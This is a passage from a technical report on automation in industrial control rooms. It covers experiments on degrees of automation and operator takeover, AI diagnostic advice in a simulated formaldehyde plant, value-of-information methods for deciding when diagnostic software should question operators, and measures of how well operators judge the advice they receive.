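Leaving the choice of action to the operator may help when the software stops producing output, but it did not noticeably help in the first capsule experiment when the software gave a wrong diagnosis. Students whose aid only named a cause accepted the wrong diagnosis about as often as those whose aid also chose and carried out the repair.

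The meta-analysis found that each increase in automation seemed to add some risk along with its benefits, including increases up to the medium degree that designers sometimes treat as a safe compromise. It recommends that operators keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where a poor takeover would be serious.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Most participants in those 18 experiments were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions with licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant and its control room. The crews used a computerised procedure system to run tests on the plant's pressure relief system. They worked either manually or with one of three degrees of automation, and in some runs a valve failed to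 close.

Crews had better situation awareness with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack model predicts. More automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with the failed valve. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the model. The procedure system never failed, so the crews never had to manage without it or notice that it was wrong. An aid that works properly should help a crew handle a broken valve. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, which is half of the trade-off. With eight crews in each condition, it could easily have missed a real difference in how they handled the failure.

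The two sides also disagree about the measure of awareness, which was based on operators' answers about which readings were important at a given moment. Wickens and colleagues argue that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, and that the answers partly reflect general knowledge of the plant. Jamieson and Skraaning had already answered a similar criticism in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, the slides of a 2018 talk. They said that the measure responded to changes in the scenarios and had worked well in another experiment at the same laboratory.

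The slides also give statistics for what appears to be the same experiment, in which the gain in awareness was only just significant (p = 0.05). The operators' own ratings were clearer and fitted the lumberjack model. With more automation, they reported more trouble staying in touch with the procedure. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because measured performance did not decline. Wickens and colleagues think the ratings deserved more weight because operators were asked directly about the problem in dispute. Ratings can be wrong, but these came from licensed professionals describing their own difficulties, and a plant whose crews reported the same would have good reason to investigate.

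Wickens and colleagues make the stronger argument about what the experiment tested. But its result still matters for chemical plants, where a valve will probably fail more often than the software that guides the operator. When equipment failed rather than the software, more automation did the crews no measurable harm.

### Other evidence from realistic settings

Jamieson and Skraaning also drew on older experiments, including one at a simulator run by the French electricity company EDF. Participants worked more efficiently with automated procedures, but the degree of automation had no detectable effect on their awareness, their workload or how they handled failures. However, they worked alone and did not have to use the system. They were mostly engineers according to one slide and licensed operators according to another.

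A 2009 study came closer to a real takeover. The automation brought a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched the data for moments when crews had lost track of what the plant was doing and flagged 17 of 144 cases as probable. After experts reviewed these cases, the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. But every crew had a highly automated plant, so the study can't show whether less automation would have left them better prepared.

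The meta-analysis included only four experiments on what Jamieson and Skraaning count as complex work, with pilots, air traffic controllers and military personnel. One of these, with air traffic controllers, tested performance after the automation failed, and the degree of automation made no difference. So neither side has much evidence on how professionals take over from failed automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning also object that "degree of automation" may not mean much in a working plant. They tried to calculate from simulator logs how automated each of six nuclear scenarios had been. The logs recorded how often and how long the controllers, protective functions and automatic sequences were active, and how often people stepped in. They could get almost any ranking of the scenarios, depending on which of these they counted. This is a good reason to distrust a single automation score for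 a whole plant, but it is less of a problem for one decision, such as whether the feed cut should wait for the operator's approval.

### What counts as a failure?

Much of the dispute comes down to what "failure" means. Skraaning and Jamieson returned to the definition of automation failure in 2024. For an operator, at least four different situations could go by that name:

| What goes wrong | In the hot reactor | Evidence on the effect of more automation |
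|---|---|---|
| The aid stops working | The screen goes blank halfway through the fault | Nine experiments in the meta-analysis: worse on average |
| The aid gives wrong advice | It reports sensor drift when the valve is stuck | First capsule experiment: no clear difference between aids |
| The equipment fails while the aid works | The aid guides the operator correctly, but the valve won't move | Jamieson and Skraaning: no detectable harm |
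| The aid meets a situation it was not built for | A leak is not on its list of faults | No separate evidence |

When the aid stops working, the operator usually notices at once, and the difficulty is catching up with the process. When the aid gives wrong advice, the operator may never realise that they need to take over. A fault that the software doesn't recognise can resemble either situation, depending on whether the software reports that it doesn't recognise the fault.

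Plants can train operators without the aid to prepare them for losing it, and with an aid that is sometimes wrong to prepare them for bad advice. The second kind of training sharply reduced errors in the capsule simulation. A supplier who reports that operators "coped well with failures" should therefore say whether the aid stopped working or gave bad advice.

### AI advice in a formaldehyde plant

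The experiments closest to ordinary chemical work used the simulated formaldehyde plant. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, divided 92 volunteers into four groups of 23:

| Group | Alarms ranked by priority | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Paper | No |
| 2 | Yes | Paper | No |
| 3 | Yes | Screen | No |
| 4 | Yes | Screen | Yes |

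Only the comparison between groups 3 and 4 isolates the effect of the AI. Comparing group 4 with group 1 would mix that effect with the effects of the alarm colours and the on-screen procedures.

The AI covered both diagnosis and the choice of action, so it crossed the boundary the meta-analysis identified. A probabilistic model of the process looked for the fault, forecast the next ten minutes and recommended a range for each setting. A second program, trained by trial and error on the simulator, picked an exact value within that range. For example, when the tank pressure controller failed, the model recommended a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour, and the second program suggested 5.6. The participant then made the change by hand.

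Each participant had 30 to 45 minutes of training and then faced three faults. In the first, the pressure controller on the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a slow backup while reducing the pump power. The third was the failure in the heat-recovery section that nobody could fix from the control room, and it set off a flood of alarms.

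Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared the groups with and without AI. The table gives the average time before participants took the first correct control action.

| Fault | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure controller | 276 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 seconds | 63 seconds |
| Heat recovery | 190 seconds | 117 seconds |

The first two differences are significant, but the third could be due to chance. In the nitrogen fault, participants with AI also switched to the backup supply sooner, after 155 seconds on average compared with 361 for those without it. Saving three minutes is valuable when a plant may trip within seven minutes.

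The advantage was smallest on the hardest fault. For that fault, the AI first recommended adjusting the cooling water by hand, which could not work, and only then told the participant to call the supervisor. The alarm flood may also have contributed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the task's difficulty.

Acting faster did not clearly make the plant safer. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) found that, in the same two groups, participants with AI were faster and followed the prescribed settings more accurately. But plant outcomes, which ranged from a safe state to a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups.

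Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the AI reduced workload, but their results only partly support this. The overall workload score did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did mental demand, time pressure or effort. Participants with AI reported less frustration, and their heart rates were somewhat lower, though that difference was borderline.

### Did the AI reduce situation awareness?

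Participants with AI scored lower on awareness when researchers questioned them during the task, but they did not rate their own awareness any lower in a questionnaire afterwards. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that participants with AI relied on it too much, while those who worked through the procedures took longer but understood more. Abbas and colleagues state in their abstract that the AI increased awareness, but they also report lower scores in their results.

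The comparison has a serious flaw, because the groups did not answer the same questions. The researchers asked participants without AI which alarm they should check first, why it had gone off and what they intended to do. They asked those with AI what the system's suggestion was about and whether it was clear what to do and why. An operator could understand the plant well and still explain the suggestion poorly.

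Participants with AI also had less time to watch the fault develop before the first question. According to *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), that question came at about the sixth minute for many participants, but as early as the second minute for those with AI, because the advice appeared sooner.

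One question, asked after participants had acted, was the same for everyone: what would now change in the system, and why? Participants with AI scored significantly lower on this question too. This is the study's best evidence that the advice reduced understanding, because predicting the effect of an action requires some knowledge of the process. It is not conclusive, because the researchers scored the answers themselves and knew who had the AI.

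Eye-tracking data fit this result. While the main alarm was active, participants with AI looked more at the suggestions and less at the procedures. But Amazu and colleagues observed that many of these participants preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when time was short. Others tried to follow both, became confused when the two seemed to conflict, and gave up on the AI. The group's average therefore includes results from people who relied on the advice and people who mostly ignored it.

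Simpler changes to the control room also helped. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu and colleagues) compared the groups without AI, using the simulator's logs. Ranking the alarms by priority made little difference on the two easier faults, but during the alarm flood it significantly reduced the share of participants who let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm. Moving the procedures from paper to the screen sped up the response to the first fault but otherwise changed little. A plant with poorly organised alarms could start by prioritising them, which does not require the operator to hand over any part of the diagnosis.

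The AI stayed available in all three scenarios and never persisted with a wrong diagnosis. The experiments therefore cover the routine performance side of the trade-off and offer some evidence on awareness, but they don't show whether people who had relied on the AI would cope worse without it. A fourth scenario without the suggestion box would have tested that directly.

### Would professionals do better?

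Students took part in all but four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, and in most of the formaldehyde study. Only three experiments used experts. Their results did not differ from the general pattern, but three experiments are too few to rule out a difference.

Research by the US nuclear regulator gives some support for using novices. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues report in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* that novices and former nuclear operators had similar workload levels on the same kinds of control-room task. The researchers had first simplified the novices' control panels to make the difficulty comparable. Participants followed rules to check a value, spot a change or operate a control. The similarity may not extend to diagnosing an unfamiliar fault, which depends much more on knowledge of the plant.

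The same research compared two ways of automating emergency procedures, which correspond roughly to approval and veto. The veto version sped up some responses, but it did not consistently reduce workload, and in some conditions it made people feel more time pressure, particularly on simpler tasks. People who expected automation to be perfect had a higher workload and more variable performance. A plant that moves from approval to veto to relieve its operators should check whether their workload actually falls.

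Professionals could be either better or worse prepared than students when the automation fails. They know the plant, work in crews and have often seen similar faults, so they should find it easier to take over the diagnosis. The capsule students had learned about their nine faults only days or hours earlier. But a professional may have used the same aid for five years and lost some diagnostic skill as a result. An experiment that switches off the aid after an hour can't measure that loss, because it only tests how well people kept track of the process during that hour.

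### Skill loss over years

The meta-analysis lists skill loss among the risks of automation, but its 18 experiments, the nuclear experiments and the formaldehyde study did not measure how diagnostic skill changes over months or years of work in a plant. Amazu and colleagues name the lack of long-term evidence as a limitation of their study. Bainbridge's prediction that operators will lose the ability to diagnose faults is reasonable, but these studies don't show how fast it happens or how much practice would prevent it.

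Measuring the effect on operators' diagnostic skill would not be difficult in principle. A plant could test its operators on simulated faults without the aid before installing it, then repeat the test every year with new faults of similar difficulty. It would need a comparison group, such as a sister plant without the aid, because staff turnover and changes in training also affect the scores. It should test newly trained operators separately because they may never learn to diagnose faults without help. An average across all staff could hide this while experienced operators remain.

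Some of the data may already exist. The US nuclear regulator's SACADA database records how licensed operators perform in training scenarios. A plant that keeps similar records from before and after it introduces an aid can look for a decline in unaided diagnosis, as long as some training sessions are run without the aid. If every simulator session uses it, scores may stay high for years while the operators' own ability to find a fault declines.

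## When should the system ask the operator a question?

A diagnostic system should ask the operator a question when the answer could change what happens next and the expected benefit outweighs the delay and interruption. This rule is decades old, but recent industrial systems built on language models rarely use it. In several of them, the operator asks the questions, and the published tests use recorded or staged faults rather than involving operators running a plant.

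A clarifying question is a request for information that could change the system's diagnosis or advice. For example, the software might ask for a reading it lacks, from a gauge on the side of the reactor. The operator can give a useful answer without knowing what is wrong. Before the restarts at Marshall, software that asked whether anyone had smelled oil might have prompted a call to the local fire service. By contrast, an operator asked to approve "cooling valve sticking, cut feed by a fifth" has to judge a conclusion, usually from the same readings the software used.

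After the operator answers a question, the system could act on its own or let the operator decide. Answering questions might also slow the loss of diagnostic skill, because someone has to go and look at the equipment, but the experiments on automation did not test this.

### Choosing the next measurement

*Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) describes an early program that chose its own questions. It diagnosed electronic circuits from a description of how each part should behave, so it didn't need a list of known faults.

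In the main example, three multipliers feed two adders. Each multiplier should output 6. The first adder adds the outputs of multipliers 1 and 2, and the second adds those of 2 and 3, so both adders should show 12. The second does, but the first shows 10. If multiplier 2 alone were broken, the second adder would normally be wrong too, so the fault is likely in multiplier 1 or adder 1, each with a probability of about 48%.

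The program then works out which point the technician should measure next. It uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain a diagnosis is. If the possible causes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is 0 bits when one cause is certain, 1 bit when two are equally likely and 2 bits when four are. For each possible measurement, the program calculates the entropy that would remain after each result and averages these values, weighted by how likely each result is. It then picks the measurement with the lowest average. In the example, it picks the output of multiplier 1. A reading of 4 would mean that multiplier 1 is broken, and a reading of 6 would point to adder 1.

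The technician measures 6, and the program now gives adder 1 a 94% chance of being the broken part. De Kleer and Williams suggest that measurement can stop when one diagnosis reaches a threshold such as 90%, or a higher one if a misdiagnosis would have serious consequences. Stopping at 90% would have been a mistake here, because they had set up the example with two broken parts, multiplier 2 and adder 2, whose errors cancelled out in the second output. It took two more measurements to find them.

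The program looked only one measurement ahead, because working out the best full sequence would have taken too long. It also assumed that every measurement took the same effort and that a reading stayed true once taken. Both assumptions suit a circuit on a bench better than a reactor. Reading a number from a screen takes seconds, but sending someone to a valve may take ten minutes, and by then the temperature will have changed.

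In *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty*, Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse (1994) treated troubleshooting as a series of decisions under uncertainty. They represented the links between parts, symptoms and repairs as a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities. They applied this approach to printing problems, photocopier feeders, cars and gas turbines.

How long each check takes can change the best order of checks. If exactly one part is broken and a technician must check parts one at a time, the fastest order on average starts with the part that has the highest probability of being broken per minute of checking. For example, the technician should check a sensor that is 20% likely to be broken and takes two minutes to check before a valve that is 30% likely and takes ten.

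A repair can also serve as a test. Breese and Heckerman (1996), in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, extended the method to actions such as repairing a part and then seeing how the device behaves. In a plant, software can sometimes run a test instead of asking the operator. With permission, it could move the cooling valve a few per cent and check whether the flow follows.

### Two questions about the hot reactor

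Entropy measures how much a question would reveal about the cause, but not whether the answer would be useful. In the hot reactor example, suppose the software estimates a 50% chance of warm cooling water, a 30% chance of a sticking valve and a 20% chance of a bad temperature sensor. It could ask the operator either of two questions. The table gives the probability of a "yes" to each question under each cause. The numbers are invented and allow for some wrong answers.

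| Question | Warm water | Sticking valve | Bad sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the local gauge agree with the high reading? | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Does the valve's position match the command? | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

The entropy is 1.49 bits before the system asks a question. The gauge question would reduce it by 0.49 bits on average and the valve question by 0.55, so the two look about equally good.

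Now suppose that each cause has its own remedy. The right remedy brings no loss. Confusing warm water with a sticking valve costs 10 units, treating a bad sensor as a real fault costs 20, and dismissing a real fault as a bad sensor costs 100. The expected loss of a remedy is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability:

| Remedy | If warm water | If sticking valve | If bad sensor | Expected loss |
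|---|---|---|---|---|
| For warm water | 0 | 10 | 20 | 7.0 |
| For a sticking valve | 10 | 0 | 20 | 9.0 |
| For a bad sensor | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80.0 |

Without more information, the best choice is to treat the problem as warm water, with an expected loss of 7.0. The value of information is the expected reduction in loss from learning an answer before acting:

value of a question = lowest expected loss now − average lowest expected loss after the answer

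The average weights each answer by its probability. After each answer, the probabilities of the causes change, and with them the expected losses:

| Answer | Chance of this answer | Water / valve / sensor | Best remedy | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge agrees | 77% | 62% / 37% / 1% | Warm water | 3.96 |
| Gauge disagrees | 23% | 11% / 7% / 83% | Warm water | 17.17 |
| Valve matches | 69.5% | 68% / 4% / 27% | Warm water | 5.90 |
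| Valve does not match | 30.5% | 8% / 89% / 3% | Sticking valve | 1.48 |

Asking about the gauge would leave the average loss at 7.0, because the operator would do the same thing whatever the gauge showed. If the gauge disagrees with the sensor, the sensor is probably bad, but there is still a 17% chance of a real fault, and ignoring a real fault carries a loss of 100. Treating the sensor as bad would therefore have an expected loss of 17.39, slightly more than the 17.17 for treating the problem as warm water.

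The valve question is worth asking because a mismatch would change the remedy. Asking it cuts the expected loss by 2.45 units, from 7.0 to 4.55. No question about the cause could reduce the expected loss by more than 7.0 units, because even a perfect answer could at most eliminate it.

Small changes can reverse the result for the gauge. If the gauge gave the wrong answer 1% of the time instead of 5%, asking about it would be worth 3.19, more than asking about the valve. If engineers set the loss from dismissing a real fault at 90 instead of 100, asking about the gauge would be worth 0.35 even at the 5% error rate. The plant therefore needs reliable error rates for its instruments, and someone with the proper authority has to set the losses.

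The order of the questions also matters. If the operator reports that the valve position matches the command, a sticking valve becomes unlikely and the gauge question becomes worth 1.58, because a disagreement would then justify treating the sensor as bad. (This assumes that, for a given cause, an error in one answer doesn't make an error in the other more likely.) Asking about the valve first, and then about the gauge only if the valve matches, reduces the expected loss to 3.45. The program should therefore recalculate the value of each question after every answer, rather than permanently discard the gauge question at the start.

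### The cost of waiting

The valve question is worth asking only if the loss from the delay and interruption is less than 2.45 units. If a field operator needs ten minutes to reach the valve, the loss from waiting must stay below about a quarter of a unit per minute. That may be true for a reactor that is warming slowly, but probably not for one close to its trip, even though the answer would be just as informative.

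The operator may be able to make waiting safer by taking a provisional action. Cutting the feed helps whether the cause is warm water or a sticking valve, so the operator could cut it at once and choose the full remedy after the field operator reports back. The software should therefore compare three options, which are asking and waiting, asking while acting provisionally, and acting immediately without asking.

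*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the concept of the value of information to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. It also cites research showing that the timing of an interruption affects the outcome of a task, and that people need time to recover from a badly timed one. A question may disrupt the operator more while they are adjusting the cooling by hand than during a quiet hour.

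In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the formula to decide when a language model should ask a question. The model lists the possible situations and gives each a probability. It then proposes questions, estimates how likely each answer is and works out how each answer would change the probabilities. The program subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value, asks the question with the highest positive result and repeats the process. When no result is positive, it acts.

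In their test closest to fault diagnosis, Dong and colleagues had the program choose among 15 medical conditions, starting from real doctor-patient conversations. A correct diagnosis earned ten points, while identifying an animal in a parallel guessing game earned one. With a small penalty for each question, their method scored 14.14 across the two tasks. Among alternatives that asked questions until the model's confidence passed a fixed level, the best scored 11.49. A fixed level ignores the stakes, requiring the same confidence to guess an animal as to diagnose an illness. Across four kinds of task and various penalties for asking, the new method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons.

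*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) later compared ways of limiting questions in simulated customer service, including an adaptation of the method of Dong and colleagues. The adaptation did not reduce the burden on users, which scored 30.7 on a 100-point scale, compared with 29.5 when the models could ask freely. It also completed the tasks slightly less well. However, it used a shortcut, comparing the expected information gain with a threshold. Information gain can be high when an answer would change nothing, as with the gauge question, so the result is stronger evidence against the shortcut than against the full formula.

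The full formula can also fail, because its probabilities come from a model that may be overconfident. If the software wrongly put warm water at 95%, a sticking valve at 3% and a bad sensor at 2%, the formula would give the valve question no value, and the software would carry on without asking when the operator's answer was most needed.

### Who asks whom in existing systems?

*Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes how Argonne National Laboratory in the United States combined its diagnostic program, PRO-AID, with GPT-4. PRO-AID uses equations for the plant's physics, such as the balance between heat entering and leaving a heat exchanger. If the two sides of an equation no longer match, the program flags the sensors and equipment involved as possible causes. Each fault upsets a particular set of equations, so PRO-AID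 identifies the fault from that set, and GPT-4 then explains the result.

In the system that Dave and colleagues demonstrated, the operator asks the questions. One function returns the diagnosis, another answers free-form questions about it, and a third describes a sensor's recent readings. Staff at a working liquid-sodium facility added a false 10 °C to one temperature sensor's reading. About a minute later, several equations stopped balancing, and the system identified the sensor. When asked why it had ruled out the other faults, it explained that they would have unbalanced different equations. Dave and colleagues demonstrated the system only on this staged fault and did not report a trial of how well operators used it.

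PRO-AID already has much of what it would need to ask the operator useful questions. If two faults violate the same equations, it could look for an extra reading that would separate them, as de Kleer and Williams's program did. The operator could supply that reading from a local gauge that isn't connected to the control system.

In Li and Zhao (2026), in *S2S-FDD*, the language model does ask for more evidence, but from the sensor database. The method works as follows:

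1. A program compares the current readings with 500 samples of normal operation and selects the sensors that depart most, or earliest, from the expected pattern.
2. The language model describes each departure in words, and the program retrieves similar cases from past fault records.
3. The model either names a fault or requests the data from another sensor. After seeing the extra data, it can also answer that it is uncertain.
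4. The program repeats the diagnosis five times and takes the most common answer.

Li and Zhao call their method zero-shot because its training includes no fault examples. They tested it on 13 recorded cases from a facility that mixes water, oil and air, and the best model got ten right. Experts later check the reports before they are added to the database of past faults. Li and Zhao describe this as human-in-the-loop, but the experts don't approve actions or supply missing evidence during the fault.

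In one of their cases, DeepSeek-R1 correctly diagnosed a blocked water line. When it ruled out another fault, its output stated that a proper check required a reading from a particular pressure sensor, which it had not been given. It could have requested the reading but answered without it. That may have been reasonable, because the other evidence supported its diagnosis, but it did not estimate how useful the reading would be.

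*Intelligent Fault Diagnosis for CNC Through the Integration of Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that comes closer to a dialogue. It diagnoses faults in computer-controlled machine tools using a knowledge graph, which is a network linking equipment, symptoms, causes and remedies. The graph has 1,549 entries from sources including about 500 fault cases and 5,000 work orders. The user scans a code on the machine with a phone to retrieve the current alarm and describes the problem. The system finds the matching part of the graph and suggests the most likely cause and a remedy. It then uses the user's replies to look for other causes.

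Experienced engineers rated the quality of the system's answers to 41 common fault scenarios, and over time its score rose above that of an engineer with two years' experience. The ratings did not measure how quickly users found real faults or whether their replies were correct.

*LLM-TSFD* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also describes its method as human-in-the-loop. Its language model manages the flow of data, corrects suspected causes, controls the other diagnostic models and decides on the results. The abstract cites a steelmaking case study as validation and gives no results for operators.

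"Human-in-the-loop" can mean that a person asks for an explanation, reviews a report afterwards, steers the search or approves an action. Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim (2026), in *Human-in-the-loop and large language models in smart manufacturing*, define it broadly as explicit and continuous human involvement in perception, decisions and control. They note that much of the literature on human-centred manufacturing remains conceptual. A buyer should ask a supplier to show an exchange in which the system requests a missing fact and changes its diagnosis because of the answer.

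Diagnostic systems commonly let the user ask the questions, as in *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025). According to *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics* (2026), most work on language models in fault diagnosis relies on sensor, operational and maintenance data. An operator who can question the software may understand its diagnosis better. But the operator has to know what to ask, and may not realise that a fact they know would settle the diagnosis.

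### Do language models know what they are missing?

The best evidence on how language models ask questions comes from office work, programming and shopping, and it is mixed. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60–80%. But when given only the question, they typically answered it directly more than 95% of the time. Even the models that asked most often requested clarification on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

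Adding relevant documents made the models even less likely to ask. This could be a problem in a plant, where designers usually supply the manual and past fault records to improve the diagnosis. The manual may describe sticking valves in detail without showing whether a particular valve is sticking.

Newer models ask more questions when they have an easy way to do so. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) removed important details from long computer tasks and gave the models a tool for questioning a simulated user. With full instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 completed every task in one set of 100 within three attempts. Its success rate fell to 47% with details missing and rose to 78% when it could ask. The simulated user could supply the missing details, so the remaining gap came partly from questions the model failed to ask or asked badly.

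Asking more often brought little benefit on those tasks. GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions as Opus 4.5 but improved by almost the same amount. On a set of programming tasks, however, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of runs and improved by 22 points, while the other models asked in at most 12% of runs and improved by at most four points. A model that asks too much in one kind of work can ask about the right amount in another, so a plant would need to test the model on the plant's own faults.

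Pu and colleagues also found that vague wording could be worse than a missing detail, because models were more likely to notice when a detail was missing. When a task mentioned only "the file", they often assumed which file it meant. A shift log that mentions "the pump" in a unit with two pumps could mislead a diagnostic system in the same way.

Models that ask relevant questions may still miss necessary ones. *Asking but Missing* (2026) examined plain-language requests for data, focusing on those that four models got wrong. Most of the models' questions were relevant, but the share of necessary points they covered varied much more. Models whose questions were more often relevant tended to cover fewer of these points. A supplier could therefore truthfully report that nearly all its system's questions were useful, even if the system often failed to ask a necessary one.

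The results of these tests may not apply well to a control room. Between 69% and 78% of the questions in *Asking but Missing* concerned what the user preferred. An operator's preferences matter much less in diagnosis than facts, such as whether a valve has moved. The simulated user in *LHAW* also answered using the correct details, which a busy operator can't always do.

Relying on a list of possible faults also limits which questions the software considers. If a leak isn't on the list, the software will not calculate the value of asking about leaks. It could ask a broad question instead, such as "Has anyone worked on this unit today?" The value of the answer is hard to estimate, but the answer may reveal a cause the software had not considered. Asking at the start of the shift would burden the operator much less than asking during a fault.

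### Too many questions in an emergency

According to Pu and colleagues, a question interrupts the person and delays the work, and asking too often reduces trust in the system. All three problems are worse during an alarm flood like the one at the Toledo refinery, where a question with every alarm would have made the operators' work harder.

Telling a model that the user is busy reduces the number of questions it asks. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was ready to answer or that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. The model asked 266 questions over 300 runs in the first case and 124 in the second. The improvement from asking also fell by about a third, from 25.6 points to 16.7. In a plant, fewer interruptions might justify the smaller improvement during a minor fault, but not when the missing fact could prevent a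 runaway reaction.

A fixed limit on the number of questions has similar effects. With no limit, the eight models in *Ask Less, Ask Better* asked an average of 2.84 questions per customer-service session. Limits of one to three questions reduced the burden on the user by 36–73%, and the models kept 86–94% of their task score. An online shop may accept the lower score, but a plant can't be sure that a limit will remove only unimportant questions, so its system should ask the most valuable ones first.

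The burden also depends on what the system asks. In that study, a question scored well only if the answer was missing from the conversation, the system could not look it up, the task needed it, and the user could supply it. "What is the reactor pressure?" fails if the control system already has a reliable reading, while "Has the technician finished work on the cooling valve?" may meet all four conditions. A version of the software that checked each proposed question against its record of earlier answers reduced the burden by another 13%, with little loss in task performance.

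Many of the models' questions combine several requests, which Pu and colleagues found to be the most common flaw. An operator who reads "Is the valve moving, has the water become warmer and did anyone replace the sensor?" may answer only the first part. Three separate questions would be clearer but would interrupt the operator three times. During a fault, the system should ask the most valuable question first and hold the others until it has the answer.

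Some emergencies leave no time for questions. If the plant will trip in seven minutes and the operator needs a ten-minute field check to answer, the answer will come too late. The system should also have a rule for when nobody replies. It could continue with the best action it has or move the process to a safer state, but it shouldn't treat silence as a "no".

### Leading questions and wrong answers

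"This looks like sensor drift. Does the local gauge confirm it?" is a leading question because it shows the operator which answer would support the software's diagnosis. In the space-capsule experiment, every student who misreported the nitrogen flow gave the value that fitted the aid's wrong diagnosis, so their answers to such a question would have supported the error.

Asking "What does the local gauge read?" before showing the diagnosis avoids suggesting an answer, and the software can then compare the operator's reading with the main sensor's. A yes-or-no question is easier to use in the value-of-information formula, which is why Dong and colleagues restrict their system to questions with a fixed set of answers. A plant could get much of both advantages by offering several temperature ranges and a "can't tell" option.

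Wrong answers reduce the value of asking. In the reactor example, let *d* be the share of sticking valves that the operator correctly reports as not matching the command. With the other numbers unchanged:

value of the valve question = 3*d* − 0.25

When *d* is 90%, the question's value is 2.45, as calculated earlier. The value falls to 1.25 at 50%, and below about 8% the question has no value. The plant can estimate *d* by comparing operators' past answers with what technicians later found.

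An operator can give an honest but wrong answer when the question is unclear. An operator who looks at a screen that shows only the commanded position will report that the valve matches its command even when it is stuck. If the software assumes someone has checked the valve itself, it will lower its estimate of the chance of a sticking valve from 30% to 4%. The request "Please ask the field operator to read the position marked on the valve stem" takes longer to answer but is much harder to misunderstand.

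Operators may also offer mistaken explanations along with their observations. *When and What to Ask* (2026) tests models separately on requests with missing details and requests with misleading claims, because a model has to correct a false claim before it can answer properly. If an operator reports that a technician replaced the cooling valve yesterday, but the technician replaced the one on the next reactor, the software could check the work order. It should also record "the gauge reads 70 °C" separately from "I think the sensor has failed", since a person's mistaken suspicion can overturn a language model's correct diagnosis, as it did in Kim's tests.

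The machine-tool system has a safeguard against wrong replies, but it works too late to help with the current fault. A language model filters users' feedback, and experts review what remains before it changes the knowledge graph. When an answer receives no feedback, Liu and colleagues' system treats it as successful and gives the same diagnosis more weight in future. A user who was too busy to reply, or who gave up and called a technician, would therefore make the system more likely to repeat a wrong diagnosis. A better test would be to ask the technician, once the emergency is over, what the fault turned out to be.

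## What helps operators check the advice they get?

Operators check advice more carefully after they have seen the software make mistakes. Of the remedies tested in simulated process control, practice with a failing aid has the best evidence, and it takes little time. But it protects people mainly against the kind of failure they saw during that practice. Displays that show what simple automation is doing have helped licensed nuclear crews. Explanations and confidence figures are less dependable, because they can make wrong advice as persuasive as right advice.

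### Two rates to measure

A remedy that makes operators suspicious will reduce commission errors, but it may also make them reject correct diagnoses. A plant therefore needs two rates, each with its own denominator:

correct acceptance = correct diagnoses accepted / all correct diagnoses given

correct rejection = wrong diagnoses rejected / all wrong diagnoses given

An operator who approves everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. One who rejects everything scores the reverse. Neither can tell right advice from wrong, which shows up in the gap between how often they accept each:

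discrimination = share of correct diagnoses accepted − share of wrong diagnoses accepted

Discrimination is the percentage of correct diagnoses an operator accepts minus the percentage of wrong ones they accept. An operator who accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 100 percentage points. In the first space-capsule experiment, students with an aid accepted nearly all the correct diagnoses and 43% of the wrong ones, so their discrimination was about 57 points.

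Accepting a wrong diagnosis and rejecting a correct one are rarely equally harmful. Suppose the software is right 95% of the time, and a new display raises the share of wrong diagnoses that operators reject from 57% to 90% but lowers the share of correct ones they accept from 100% to 95%. Over 1,000 diagnoses, operators would accept about 16 fewer wrong ones and reject about 48 more correct ones. The display is worth having only if accepting a wrong diagnosis does at least about three times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That may well be true if the wrong diagnosis leaves a stuck cooling valve undetected, but probably not if it sends a technician to the wrong pump.

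An operator who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the real cause before the plant trips, so a trial should also record whether operators do this and how long they take.

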